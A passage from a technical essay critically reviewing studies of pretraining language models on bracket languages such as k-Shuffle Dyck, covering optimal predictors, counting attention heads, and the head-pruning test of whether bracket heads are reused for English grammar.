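| Closing 17 | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Each of the other 62 closing brackets | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For k-Shuffle Dyck, the predictor needs the set of open kinds and the total depth, which it uses only to tell when the cap of 16 applies. To keep the set up to date, it must count the open brackets of each kind, since closing one of two open 3s leaves that kind open. It never needs the position of an opening bracket. This would still be true if the generator picked one of the open brackets at random instead of one of the open kinds. The probability would then be 33% for closing 3 and 17% for closing 17, so the predictor would need the counts themselves.

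A model that ignores the earlier symbols can do no better than give each of the 128 symbols the same probability, for a loss of 4.85. The best predictor has a loss of 3.12 in the example above. Over a long string, depths 1 to 15 are about equally common and depths 0 and 16 are half as common, so on average eight brackets are open. The lowest possible average loss is then about 3.7 for k-Shuffle Dyck and 2.7 for k-Dyck, where only one type of closing bracket can ever come next.

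### Does k-Shuffle Dyck teach nesting?

Hu and colleagues suggest that training on brackets creates representations suited to hierarchical structure, but the best predictor for k-Shuffle Dyck doesn't depend on hierarchy. It gives the same probabilities after `([` as after `[(`, so recording which bracket contains which doesn't improve a model's predictions.

In English, the order in which the verbs appear matters. If plural and singular subjects are two kinds of opening bracket and their verbs are the matching closing brackets, the unfinished sentence "The keys that the man" has one bracket of each kind open. A k-Dyck predictor predicts a singular verb, such as "holds", because "the man" is the most recent subject. A k-Shuffle Dyck predictor correctly tracks that one singular and one plural verb are still to come, but it doesn't track which comes first, so it gives "holds" and "hold" equal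 probability.

In Hu and colleagues' main experiment, k-Dyck and k-Shuffle Dyck were practically tied on both BLiMP and loss. If the gain came from learning to match nested pairs, k-Dyck should have beaten k-Shuffle Dyck on grammar. Models may still transfer a weaker syntactic ability, tracking which dependencies are open, but this is hard to distinguish from a general memory for which symbols have occurred.

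### Does it teach retrieval?

Yamaguchi and colleagues hold that brackets help because predicting them requires a model to go back to a specific earlier position. The optimal predictor for k-Shuffle Dyck does not do this, at least for strings that follow Hu and colleagues' closing rule. In k-Dyck, the model does have to go back, to find the type of the latest bracket still open. If going back were what helped, k-Dyck should have improved verbatim retrieval more, but k-Shuffle Dyck led to the larger improvement.

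The distances between matching brackets may explain this. In both languages, an average of eight brackets are open and half of all symbols are opening brackets, so a bracket stays open for an average of 8 ÷ ½ = 16 symbols. In k-Dyck, just over half of all brackets close immediately, and the rest stay open for about 33 symbols on average. A model can therefore get many closing brackets right by looking only at the previous symbol. In k-Shuffle Dyck, only about one bracket in nine closes immediately, so a model has to combine information from symbols scattered over the last few dozen positions.

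This suggests a looser retrieval account, in which training on k-Shuffle Dyck teaches a model to draw on the whole recent context rather than look up a single position. This account is speculative and fits poorly with the idea that brackets give a model practice at finding one token among hundreds. In either language, few matching brackets are more than 200 symbols apart.

### Counting by spreading attention evenly

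A single attention head can collect everything that the k-Shuffle Dyck predictor needs, as Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) show in *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*. Their construction gives each kind of bracket its own coordinate, where an opening bracket is +1 and a closing bracket is −1. The head gives equal weight to every symbol so far, so its output for each kind is the number of unclosed brackets divided by the number of symbols so far. The table shows this for a string of five symbols.

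| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol | open 3 | open 17 | open 3 | open 5 | close 5 |
| Kind 3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/4 | 2/5 |
| Kind 17 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/5 |
| Kind 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |

At position 5 the open brackets are again 3, 3 and 17. The feed-forward network only has to check which values are above zero. The average no longer contains any information about where the open brackets are, but the prediction doesn't need that information.

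Small trained transformers do something very similar. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained models on strings of up to 50 symbols with two kinds of bracket and examined the smallest one that also handled longer strings. The outputs of its attention layer correlated at about 0.99 with the ratio of depth to length. It spread its attention evenly, and the vectors for opening and closing brackets were opposite in sign and similar in size.

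That model had no explicit information about position. Such models got 93% of strings between 101 and 150 symbols completely right, compared with 63% for models with absolute position encodings and 4% for models with relative ones. Pythia, which Hu and colleagues used, has relative encodings, so it may not learn to count this cleanly. Its strings are also much longer. At position 2,000, one open bracket changes the average by only 1/2,000, which the network has to distinguish from zero.

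Two later studies looked for the counts inside trained models. *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2025) trained small transformers on strings with one, two, four and six kinds of bracket, where different kinds may cross, and found that their hidden states encode a depth for each kind. Singh's *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers* (2026) tested whether a model uses this information. Singh trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the depth of one kind from the hidden state, and then removed the direction in the hidden state that the probe relied on most. With six kinds of bracket, the share of strings the model got completely right fell to nearly zero. Removing random directions had no effect.

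Both papers found a set of counters, as the optimal predictor requires. They call these representations stacks, but a stack of identical brackets holds only one number, its height. The evidence comes only from a model with one layer and four heads. Singh altered only the final hidden state, which shows that the output layer reads the depths but not how the heads compute them. A Pythia model with 64 kinds of bracket might use another method.

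### What the depth cap changes

Capping the number of open brackets at 16 makes both k-Shuffle Dyck and k-Dyck regular languages. For 64 kinds of bracket, a k-Shuffle Dyck generator has about 2.7 × 10¹⁶ states, one for each possible set of counts. A k-Dyck generator has about 8 × 10²⁸, because it also has to record the order of the open brackets.

Capping the nesting depth can make a language harder for a transformer, even though it puts the language in a simpler formal class. In 1-Dyck with no cap, an opening bracket is always allowed. With a cap of four, a model has to detect when four brackets are open. An attention head that weights all positions equally cannot do this after a run of opening brackets, because the ratio of depth to length is 1 however long the run is. Bhattamishra and colleagues prove that a transformer without position encodings fails on 1-Dyck with any cap of two or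 more. With encodings, their models got 90% of strings completely right at a cap of four, but only 3% of longer strings.

This difficulty hardly matters for Hu and colleagues' strings, because the depth is 16 at only about one position in 32. A model that did not account for the cap would give half its probability to opening brackets at those positions, which would increase its loss by ln 2, or 0.69, at each one. Averaged over the string, this adds 0.02 to a loss of about 3.7. A model can therefore do nearly as well as the optimal predictor using only the set of bracket kinds that are currently open.

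### Matching brackets by depth

For k-Dyck, the natural solution uses two layers. Heads in the first layer compute the depth at each position. A head in the second layer then attends from the current position to the latest opening bracket that raised the depth to its present level, and copies that bracket's type.

Yao, Peng and colleagues (2021) prove in *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* that a two-layer transformer can generate k-Dyck with a limit on depth. They argue that the limit also makes the language a better model of English, where nesting is shallow. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020) found attention patterns in trained models that were compatible with a stack. An attention head with such a pattern looks up a particular earlier token, as the retrieval account requires, and follows the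 nesting, as the syntax account requires.

However, a model can also solve k-Dyck without such a head. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, studied k-Dyck with a depth limit and a sampling rule almost identical to Hu and colleagues'. They assumed that the first layer labels each bracket with its kind and depth. Under minor assumptions, they proved that the model predicts optimally at every length if and only if the second layer meets a *balance condition*, which requires matched pairs of brackets to cancel out because a closed pair does not affect what comes next.

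Evenly spread attention meets this condition. In `([{}`, the contributions of `{` and `}` cancel, which leaves a round bracket at depth 1 and a square bracket at depth 2. The current depth is 2, so the feed-forward network picks the square bracket. The head only adds up labelled symbols, much as in the counting solution, and the feed-forward network does the matching. So a model must identify the most recent unmatched bracket to predict k-Dyck, but it doesn't need a head that attends specifically to that bracket.

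Wen and colleagues confirmed that models whose attention is fixed to be even predict k-Dyck with over 99% accuracy. It is less clear whether a model would find this solution with 64 kinds of bracket. The feed-forward network in the proof has six layers, and their width grows with k²D², where D is the maximum depth. For 64 kinds and a depth of 16, the width is on the order of a million units. Wen and colleagues say that the construction can probably be improved.

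Ordinary training produces many different solutions. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer models with one head per layer on strings with two kinds of bracket, a depth of at most four and fewer than 28 symbols. All the models predicted closing brackets with at least 97% accuracy, but most of their attention patterns did not resemble a stack. The squared difference between the attention patterns of models trained from 40 random initializations averaged 2.20 on one 16-symbol string, compared with 2.85 for random patterns. It fell to 0.24 when they fixed the first layer to output only each bracket's kind and depth, so most of the variation depends on what the first layer outputs.

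These models had not learned the exact rule either. Their accuracy was well short of perfect on strings of 400 to 500 symbols, but adding a training term that encouraged balanced attention raised it. A model can therefore predict its training strings almost perfectly with a method that fails on longer ones.

This makes it difficult to say what transfers from training on brackets. Two models with the same loss on k-Dyck may have learned different computations, with one looking up earlier tokens and the other summing over them. The first might help more with verbatim retrieval, and the second with keeping track of which symbols have occurred. If so, the benefit could vary between random seeds for reasons unrelated to the formal language, although nobody has tested this in models that go on to train on English.

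### Bracket heads learned from ordinary text

Models can also form bracket heads without any training on a formal language. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, trained a two-layer attention-only transformer on part of the Pile, a large and varied collection of text. One head in the second layer specialized in matching brackets, and disabling it by mean ablation sharply increased the loss on synthetic sentences with parentheses.

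For nested brackets, this head relied on heads in the first layer. Wang and colleagues replaced the output of a group of first-layer heads with its average, but only in the bracket head's input. This raised the loss on nested brackets but had little effect on brackets without nesting by the end of training. The first-layer heads had at first memorized common token sequences on their own, and later came to support the bracket head. Nested matching thus used both layers, as in the two-layer solution for k-Dyck.

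This finding weakens one possible argument for the syntax account, because a head that matters for brackets after a model has trained on text may have learned to match them from the text. Bracket phases might still make such heads form sooner or in greater numbers. But Hu and colleagues used web text from C4, which probably has fewer nested brackets than the Pile, which includes computer code, so the heads may be rarer in their models. Wang and colleagues' head also matched parentheses, and they did not test whether it helps with links between words, such as agreement.

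### What syntactic heads do in English

More recent work suggests that many of the heads involved in English grammar in large language models concentrate their attention on particular words. *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths* (Sashida, Kojima and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B. For each head and each word in a corpus of parsed sentences, the study found the earlier word that received the most attention and checked whether a grammatical relation connects the two.

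In "He sat on the chair", "sat" is directly related to "chair", and "on" belongs to "chair". An attention head can also link "sat" to "on" indirectly, through "chair". In GPT-2 XL, the best head for direct links like "sat" and "chair" found 41% of them, while the best head for indirect links like "sat" and "on" found 71%. Some of this difference is due to heads that simply attend to the previous word. When pairs of neighbouring words were excluded, the indirect links still scored higher, at 57% to 41%. But for links like the one between "book" and "of" in "a book of science", excluding neighbouring words reduced the indirect score from 76% to 37%, below the 43% for direct links.

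Sashida and colleagues then flattened the attention of the highest-scoring heads by leaving the weight on the first token unchanged and spreading the rest evenly over the other tokens up to the current one. Heads in the counting solution for brackets already attend evenly, so this would barely change them. In GPT-2 XL, flattening a tenth of all heads had the following effects, in percentage points.

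| Heads flattened | Fall in BLiMP | Fall in LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Best 10% for direct links | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| Best 10% for indirect links | 4.8 | 25.2 |
| Both groups together | 7.1 | 33.0 |

All of these drops were larger than those from flattening attention in the same number of random heads. The heads therefore do something that uniform attention cannot, which makes them more like the lookup solution for k-Dyck than the counting solution for k-Shuffle Dyck. The much larger drops on LAMBADA, which tests last-word prediction, suggest that heads that follow grammatical links also help recall earlier content. The same head could therefore serve both syntax and retrieval, and disabling it would not separate the two.

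The method is biased because it selects heads for pointing at particular words. A head that counts open dependencies would score poorly and go untested, even if the model relied on it for grammar. The advantage over random heads was also smaller for Llama 3 on LAMBADA, and for loosely attached clauses, such as the second half of "Just go here, it's simply amazing", flattening the chosen heads did about as much harm as flattening random ones.

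If k-Shuffle Dyck does produce evenly attending heads in a model like Pythia, those heads would have to learn to select particular words before they could function like these English heads. Training on text might teach them this more easily than it could build the heads from random weights, since they would already combine information from many earlier tokens. But this would change what the heads compute rather than reuse a finished mechanism.

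## The head-ablation test of reuse

The gains Hu and colleagues report show that a bracket phase helps a model, but not which parts of the model are responsible. Their evidence that attention heads carry over from brackets to English comes from a separate five-step experiment. They identified the heads a model relied on for brackets and later checked how well it predicted English with only those heads working.

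1. Train Pythia-160M on k-Shuffle Dyck for 500 steps.
2. Freeze the weights and search for a set of heads that can predict brackets without the others. Record it as a mask, a list with a 1 for each head to keep and a 0 for each head to disable.
3. Switch all the heads back on and train the model on C4 as usual.
4. Apply the old mask to the newly trained model, disabling every head marked 0 by mean ablation.
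5. Compare the loss and the BLiMP score with those from random masks, which keep equally many heads chosen at random, and from the complement, which keeps exactly the heads that the mask disables.

Step 3 changes the weights of every head, so the mask carries over only each head's position in the network, such as head 4 of layer 7. If training on English had reassigned the heads' roles without regard to their earlier ones, the old mask would do no better in step 5 than a random one. Hu and colleagues set out to reject this null hypothesis.

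### Learning a mask by gradient descent

Pythia-160M has 12 layers of 12 heads. There are about 10⁴² ways to choose half of those 144 heads, which is too many to test, so Hu and colleagues used the pruning method from *The Heuristic Core* (Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen, 2024), a study of how language models generalize.

Gradient descent improves a quantity by many small adjustments, but a head in a mask is either on or off. The method gets around this by giving each head a number m between 0 and 1. With mean ablation, the natural way to apply such a number is to mix the head's actual output, a, with its average output, ā:

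output = m · a + (1 − m) · ā

At m = 1 the head works normally, and at m = 0 only the average is left. The effect of a small change in m on the loss L is

dL/dm = g · (a − ā)

where g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the head's output. If the result is negative, turning the head up improves the predictions. One backward pass through the network gives this value for all 144 heads at once, which makes the search cheap.

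The method adds a penalty that grows with the number of heads kept. Without it, the search would keep almost every head, because most of them help a little. Suppose the penalty is 0.05 per head. If disabling head A would raise the bracket loss by 0.30 and disabling head B would raise it by 0.01, A is worth keeping and B is not, so A's number moves towards 1 and B's towards 0. The penalty pushes the share of disabled heads towards a chosen value, the target sparsity. At the end, every number above a threshold becomes 1 and the rest become 0.

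Bhaskar and colleagues measure harm by how far the pruned model's predictions are from the full model's. Hu and colleagues describe a trade-off between sparsity and the loss on bracket strings. The two measures should select similar heads if the full model already predicts brackets almost as well as possible, because average loss is the lowest possible loss plus a term for how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. After only 500 steps, the model may not predict brackets that well.

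### Different seeds, different masks

The search is partly random, so a different seed can give a different mask. Bhaskar and colleagues examined this in a BERT model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They pruned it with 12 seeds, removing half of its components each time. All 12 pruned models came within about 3 points of the full model's accuracy on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy varied widely on trick questions. For example, "The actor ran" does not follow from "If the artist slept, the actor ran", and accuracy on questions of this type ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%.

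The 12 masks nevertheless shared nine heads, which also appeared in all 12 masks that removed 70% of the components. Four of the nine attended to words that occurred in both sentences, and most of the others attended to the previous word, the next word or a separator. So a mask found this way probably contains a few heads that the task needs and others that the search could have replaced with similar ones.

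Hu and colleagues report one bracket subnetwork and do not say whether other pruning seeds gave the same heads. Their result does not require a unique mask, since any mask that outperforms random ones shows some transfer. But if the mask is not unique, it is unclear which heads are responsible. Simple heads that recur across seeds, such as ones that attend to repeated tokens, could also be useful for English without representing syntax.

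### What replaces a disabled head

The simplest way to disable a head is to set its output to zero, but Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) explain in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that this can damage a model even when the head carries no useful information. Suppose one number in a head's output always lies between 4 and 6, and the later layers have learned to treat 5 as neutral. Setting it to zero gives those layers an input far outside the range they can handle. Replacing it with its average, 5, removes only the variation between texts, which carries the information.

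Mean ablation can also produce unusual inputs, though it does less harm. If a head outputs +1 for a singular subject and −1 for a plural one, the average is about 0, which the head never outputs in normal use. Hanna and colleagues prefer to insert the head's output on a contrasting sentence, such as "The key on the cabinet" in place of "The keys on the cabinet". This requires pairs of matching sentences, which exist for agreement tests but not for ordinary web text, so it would not suit Hu and colleagues' measurement of loss on C4.

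### How many heads the mask keeps

To disable 50% of the heads, Hu and colleagues had to set the target sparsity to 70%. They do not explain the gap. The penalty only pushes sparsity towards the target, and the bracket loss may have prevented the removal of more heads, or many values may have ended just above the threshold. The paper doesn't give the number of disabled heads, but half of 144 is 72.

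The 72 heads are a large subnetwork, since one head that attends evenly can in principle gather all the information k-Shuffle Dyck requires. Either the trained model divides the counting among many heads, or the mask includes some that contribute little to predicting brackets. Hu and colleagues chose the 50% figure in advance and did not look for the smallest set of heads that preserves performance. They also do not report how well the 72 heads predict brackets on their own, which would show how much of the bracket computation the mask captures.

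### Results on loss and grammar

The table shows the results after training on C4. The second column gives the number of bracket heads in each set, which is about 36 of the 72, give or take three, for a random half of the heads and zero for the complement. The full model's scores come from Hu and colleagues' main experiment on k-Shuffle Dyck, and the perplexities are calculated from the losses.

| Heads kept | Bracket heads among them | Loss on C4 | Perplexity | BLiMP |
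|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 144 | 72 | 3.74 | 42 | 0.718 |
| Bracket subnetwork | 72 | 4.23 | 69 | 0.691 |
| Random half | about 36 | 4.76 | 117 | 0.652 |
| Complement | 0 | 5.9 | 365 | 0.583 |

The bracket subnetwork beat the random masks on both measures, and Hu and colleagues report a p-value far below 0.001. They do not name the statistical test or say how many random masks they drew. The complement did much worse than the random masks. They conclude that the subnetwork "continues to play a critical role" after training on English.

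On BLiMP, the full model is 21.8 points above chance. The bracket subnetwork keeps 88% of that margin and its complement keeps 38%, but even a random half of the heads keeps 70%. The differences are larger on loss, where the random half has a perplexity 70% higher than the bracket subnetwork's.

The complement adds less independent evidence than it may seem to, because if the mask has selected heads of above-average importance, the remaining heads must be below average and will score low. The size of the deficit is more informative. Going from 72 bracket heads to about 36 raises the loss by 0.53, and going from 36 to none raises it by another 1.14. If each head made its own separate contribution, the two steps would raise the loss by about the same amount. The model seems to work fairly well without some of the bracket heads, as long as others remain.

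Hu and colleagues call the subnetwork's performance close to that of the full network, which is generous. Disabling the other 72 heads raises the loss by 0.49, more than 12 times the 0.039 improvement from the bracket phase. They acknowledge that the heads outside the subnetwork play a role in processing English. The test therefore supports the claim that the heads that mattered for brackets matter more for English than the average head, but the rest still matter a good deal.

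The 2026 studies by Yamaguchi et al., Stern et al., and Riazhskykh et al. dispute what causes the gains, but their main texts contain no pruning test of this kind, so they neither confirm nor contradict the result directly.

### Morphology and syntax

If the bracket heads carry syntax, disabling the others should do little harm to syntax and more to other knowledge. In an earlier version of the paper, Hu and colleagues reported that this pruning harmed morphology much more than syntax and semantics. They concluded that the subnetwork mostly implements syntax and that the heads that drive morphology lie outside it. They did not give figures for the two groups.

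The final version leaves out the claim of a syntactic subnetwork and gives the changes for 13 individual phenomena. The table compares them with the change due to the bracket phase, which is the difference, before pruning, between the k-Shuffle Dyck model and the model with no first phase. All changes are in percentage points.

| Phenomenon | Group | Accuracy, all heads | Change after pruning | Change from bracket phase |
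|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement | Morphology | 75.8 | −12.1 | +1.3 |
| Irregular forms ("broke", "broken") | Morphology | 92.1 | −7.6 | +4.2 |
| Anaphor agreement ("herself") | Morphology | 86.7 | −7.5 | +3.4 |
| Licensing of words like "ever" | Syntax and semantics | 58.3 | −4.8 | +6.6 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | Syntax and semantics | 68.9 | −4.7 | −1.6 |
| Argument structure ("Diane screamed Alan") | Syntax and semantics | 72.3 | −3.8 | +0.2 |
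| Selection (which nouns suit a verb) | Syntax and semantics | 77.5 | −2.8 | +2.2 |
| Ellipsis (omitted words) | Syntax and semantics | 73.5 | −2.7 | +1.1 |
| Control and raising | Syntax and semantics | 71.6 | −0.8 | −1.1 |
| Binding | Syntax and semantics | 73.6 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Determiner–noun agreement ("these books") | Morphology | 86.8 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Island effects | Syntax and semantics | 57.1 | +2.1 | +2.4 |
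| Quantifiers | Syntax and semantics | 72.1 | +2.1 | +1.7 |

The three largest losses are all in morphology. Hu and colleagues note that these categories require knowledge of word forms and mostly use sentences of around four words. They suggest that such knowledge is less related to the dependencies in a formal language. The small losses on binding and on control and raising fit this explanation, because both depend on sentence structure.

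Determiner–noun agreement does not fit, because it also depends on word forms (a model has to know that "books" is plural) yet lost almost nothing. Subject–verb agreement is a more serious problem for the syntax view. BLiMP files it under morphology, but it is the standard example of a link between two words and the natural counterpart of an opening bracket and its partner. The bracket heads should be good at it, yet it lost the most. This may be because the subject in a four-word sentence is usually right next to the verb, so agreement depends on heads that attend to the previous word. Training on k-Shuffle Dyck does little to encourage such heads, because only about one bracket in nine closes immediately.

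Morphology also improved after the bracket phase, even though three of its four categories suffered most from the pruning. In the earlier version, Hu and colleagues call this a second-order effect, meaning that learning structure first also helps a model learn things other than structure. Perhaps a model that already has heads for long-distance links can devote more of its later training to word forms. But the gain could equally come from better-scaled weights, which would help all the heads, including those outside the mask.

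Hu and colleagues break down the scores by phenomenon only for the bracket subnetwork. Without the same breakdown for random masks, we cannot tell whether the losses on agreement come from keeping bracket heads in particular or from disabling any 72 heads, since agreement may be easily disrupted.

### Reuse of heads that look up a transformation

Lindemann, Koller and Titov (2024) make a stronger case for reuse, using a different kind of synthetic training, because they identified what the heads do before testing whether the model reuses them. In *Strengthening Structural Inductive Biases by Pre-training to Perform Syntactic Transformations*, they took T5-base, a 222-million-parameter model already trained on text, and trained it further on 4.2 million artificial rewriting tasks made from 2.1 million real English sentences.

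Every task came with a list of instructions, each pairing a grammatical relation with one of 14 operations. For "Mary saw a cat", the instruction to reverse the object relation gives "a cat Mary saw", and another instruction puts the object in labelled brackets, as in "Mary saw ( obj a cat )". The model never received the sentence's parse tree, so it had to work out which words formed the object.

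Lindemann and colleagues found heads that attended from a word to the instruction for that word's relation. They looked at cases where a head put at least half its attention on one position, and called it a look-up head for a relation if that position held the instruction for the word's own relation in over 70% of those cases. For example, head 6 in layer 10 attended from an object to the instruction for objects. They found seven look-up heads for adjectives that modify nouns.

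After this phase, they trained the model further on ten new rewriting tasks, replacing the written instructions with blank vectors that the model could adjust. If the model reused its old heads, it should store instructions in those vectors and read them with the same heads. Blocking the relevant look-up heads from attending to the vectors lowered accuracy by 30 points on average, while blocking randomly chosen look-up heads lowered it by less than one point. They could also decode many of the correct instructions from the vectors.

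The experiments also covered three realistic tasks, with only 100 training examples each. The table gives the share of exactly correct outputs for plain T5 and for the model with the extra training, and shows whether blocking the look-up heads did more harm than blocking random heads.

| Task | Plain T5 | With synthetic training | Look-up heads matter more than random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active to passive | 40.2% | 57.9% | Yes |
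| Emphasizing an adjective | 7.3% | 10.9% | Yes |
| Emphasizing a verb | 3.5% | 3.4% | No |

The model reused the heads in the two tasks that benefited from the synthetic training, but not in the third, which did not benefit. This pattern is consistent with reuse causing the gain, although three tasks are very few. Hu and colleagues could run a similar check by pruning a model after training it on the copy language ww, which did not improve its loss on English. If the ww heads also beat random masks on English, the test would be detecting something other than the cause of the gain.

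Lindemann and colleagues' result does not transfer directly to brackets, because reuse is much easier in their setting. Their synthetic tasks used English sentences, the model already knew English, and 100 examples leave little time for the heads to change. A bracket model has seen no words when it starts training on English, and it trains on about 650 million tokens before Hu and colleagues apply the mask.

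### Separate components for hierarchical and linear rules

Under the subnetworks hypothesis, models have distinct components for hierarchical structure. Sankaranarayanan, Hadfield-Menell and Mueller (2025) looked for such components in *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models*. They used six models trained on ordinary text, from Qwen 2 with 0.5 billion parameters to Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, and wrote 18 small grammars in English, Italian and Japanese.

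Half of the grammars followed normal syntax, as in "a woman reads a chapter". The other half followed rules that count word positions, which no human language is thought to use. One of these puts "doesn't" in the fifth position, so that "a woman reads a doesn't chapter" counts as correct. After ten labelled examples, the model had to classify a new sentence as following the rule or not.

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues ranked neurons, here meaning single numbers in the output of an attention or feed-forward layer, by almost the same product as in the mask search. They multiplied the gradient by the difference between the neuron's value on the sentence and its value on a minimally different sentence with the opposite answer. They then took the top 1% of neurons for each grammar. In all three languages, these sets overlapped significantly more between two hierarchical grammars than between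 a hierarchical and a linear one.

In a mean-ablation check, disabling the neurons for hierarchical grammars reduced accuracy on hierarchical sentences more than disabling the neurons for linear grammars did, and the reverse held for linear sentences. Disabling random neurons, drawn so that each layer lost the same number, reduced accuracy less than disabling either set. Hu and colleagues do not describe such a control. The hierarchical neurons also influenced the model's judgments of sentences made of invented words, so they do not depend on familiar vocabulary.

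This result makes reuse more plausible. If a model has a mechanism for hierarchical structure that works without real words, training on meaningless symbols could in principle build part of it. However, the neurons may instead register whether text looks like normal English. The incorrect sentences for the hierarchical grammars swapped the last two words, as in "a woman reads chapter a", and a model can detect that error without representing hierarchy. The models also never trained on brackets alone, so the study does not show that hierarchical symbols and hierarchical sentences share components. k-Shuffle Dyck is a doubtful candidate for this kind of reuse, since the best predictor for it ignores nesting.

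### How far the circuits for grammatical tasks overlap

Hanna and colleagues' results weaken the case for a single subnetwork for syntax. They compared the circuits for ten tasks in five models with two to eight billion parameters. Five tasks concern the form of language: subject–verb agreement, agreement between a pronoun and a gendered noun, the use of words like "ever", the plural of an invented noun ("one trult, two trults"), and category words ("Roses are a type of flower"). The other five concern reasoning and knowledge, such as tracking which object is in which box or recalling a country's capital.

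Their circuits consist of connections between components, not whole heads. For each task, they ranked the connections by an estimate of their effect and kept the smallest number of top-ranked ones that preserved 85% of the model's performance. The formula is

faithfulness = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the performance of the full model, m_C is the performance when only the circuit receives the correct input, and m_∅ is the performance when every part receives the contrasting input. The circuits were tiny, from 0.71% of all connections for subject–verb agreement to 3.00% for a question about coloured objects.

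The overlap between two circuits was the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. If two circuits have 100 connections each and share 26, the overlap is 26/174, or 0.15, which was the median for pairs of language-form tasks. The median for a language-form task and a reasoning or knowledge task was only slightly lower, at 0.11. Most overlaps were larger than expected by chance, and agreement, "ever" and the invented plurals formed a loose group, but nothing like a common grammar circuit appeared. The results were similar for circuits of whole heads and feed-forward layers, which included about a quarter of the model on average.

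A different comparison gave more support to the idea of shared grammar. Hanna and colleagues ran one task with another task's circuit and measured how much of the performance remained. The median was 0.11 between two language-form tasks, and 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction, between a language-form task and one of the others. When they grouped the tasks by these scores, the five language-form tasks formed their own cluster. Circuits for different grammatical tasks can therefore partly substitute for one another even though they share few connections.

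If English grammar relies on many small, mostly separate circuits, a bracket phase is unlikely to supply a complete mechanism for it, but could supply a few heads that several of those circuits use. Separate circuits would also fit the uneven losses across phenomena in Hu and colleagues' experiment, since pruning would spare the circuits that lie within the 72 heads and break the others. A mask that keeps half of all heads is large enough to contain parts of almost every circuit, which helps explain why even random halves keep most of the BLiMP margin.

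The parts the ten tasks did share were mostly feed-forward layers. Every circuit included every feed-forward layer, and connections between these layers made up nearly all of the common core. Bhaskar and colleagues likewise found that the search never pruned a feed-forward layer, though it could have. Hu and colleagues disabled only attention heads, so every mask in their test leaves the feed-forward layers intact. If a bracket phase improves English partly by training these layers, the subnetwork, the random masks and the complement would all benefit, and comparing them would not reveal it.

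## What head ablation can and cannot show

The statement that a model "reuses" its bracket heads for English combines four claims. The table lists the evidence that would support each claim and how much of that evidence the pruning test can provide.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What the pruning test provides |
|---|---|---|
| The heads matter for brackets | With only these heads working, the model still predicts brackets well | The search chose the heads for this, but no score for the 72 heads on brackets |
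| The same heads matter for English | They do better on English than other sets of the same size | A comparison with random masks and with the complement |
| They matter more for English because of the bracket phase | Their advantage is larger than in a model that never saw brackets | No comparison in the main text |
| They do the same computation in both cases | They carry corresponding information, in the same way, for brackets and for English | No test |

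Hu and colleagues claim more in their abstract than the test supports. They describe heads as "acquired" during the bracket phase, which implies that the phase made them important. The subnetworks hypothesis makes the even stronger claim that these heads later represent the hierarchical structure of English. But a head could count open brackets after 500 steps and look up the subject of a verb 10,000 steps later. The mask would contain that head, and the test would count it as reused even though its function had changed.

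### Random masks matched by layer

The random masks keep as many heads as the bracket mask, but the main text mentions no other restriction, so the heads may come from any layer. Suppose the bracket mask keeps 10 of the 12 heads in each of the first six layers and 2 of the 12 in each of the last six, for a total of 72. A random mask would keep about 36 heads in the first six layers, with a standard deviation of 3, so practically none would keep 60. If English depends more on the early layers, the bracket mask will beat the random masks even if its heads were chosen at random within each layer.

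Hu and colleagues do not report the real distribution in their main text, but a lopsided one is plausible because the best predictor for k-Shuffle Dyck needs only one layer of counting. Ablation also tends to exaggerate the importance of early layers. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled the layers of a seven-billion-parameter model one at a time. The early layers had almost no direct influence on the output, but disabling them changed it a great deal because later layers depend on them.

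The remedy is to draw random masks that keep the same number of heads in each layer as the bracket mask does. The example above still allows about 7 × 10²¹ such masks. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues drew their random neurons this way, but Sashida and colleagues, in their 2026 study of syntactic heads, matched only the total number of heads.

### A model that never saw brackets

The most important missing control is a model trained on English without the bracket phase. Some heads might be useful for English whatever the model trained on first. If the search for bracket heads happened to find those heads, the ablation test would succeed even without any transfer.

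The quantity to compare is the advantage of the bracket heads over random heads. In the bracket-trained model it is

4.76 − 4.23 = 0.53

in units of loss on C4. If the same 72 positions had an advantage of 0.50 in a plain model, the bracket phase would account for only 0.03 of it. If they had none, the whole advantage would come from the phase.

This control works only if both models start from the same random weights. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that the position of a head within its layer is arbitrary, so head 4 of layer 7 in one model need not correspond to head 4 of layer 7 in another. With different starting weights, the control would test only whether the mask favours useful layers. With the same starting weights, it would also detect heads whose starting weights were already promising.

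Even a clear difference between the two models might only reflect the size of the heads' outputs. Training on brackets may enlarge the outputs of some heads more than others. Disabling a head with a large output does more damage, so the search would keep those heads, and English training might then build on them because they already have more influence. They would be important in both phases without having learned anything about brackets that helps with English. Random masks do not control for this, since they include heads with large outputs and heads with small ones.

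One could test whether head output size explains the bracket mask's advantage on English by comparing it with random masks whose heads had similar output sizes at the end of the bracket phase. A second test could use the model that Hu and colleagues first trained on random integers. Those integers follow no rule, so a mask found on them can reflect only the size, layer or starting weights of the heads. If that mask also beat random masks on English, the bracket result could be explained without a learned rule.

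### Several trained models

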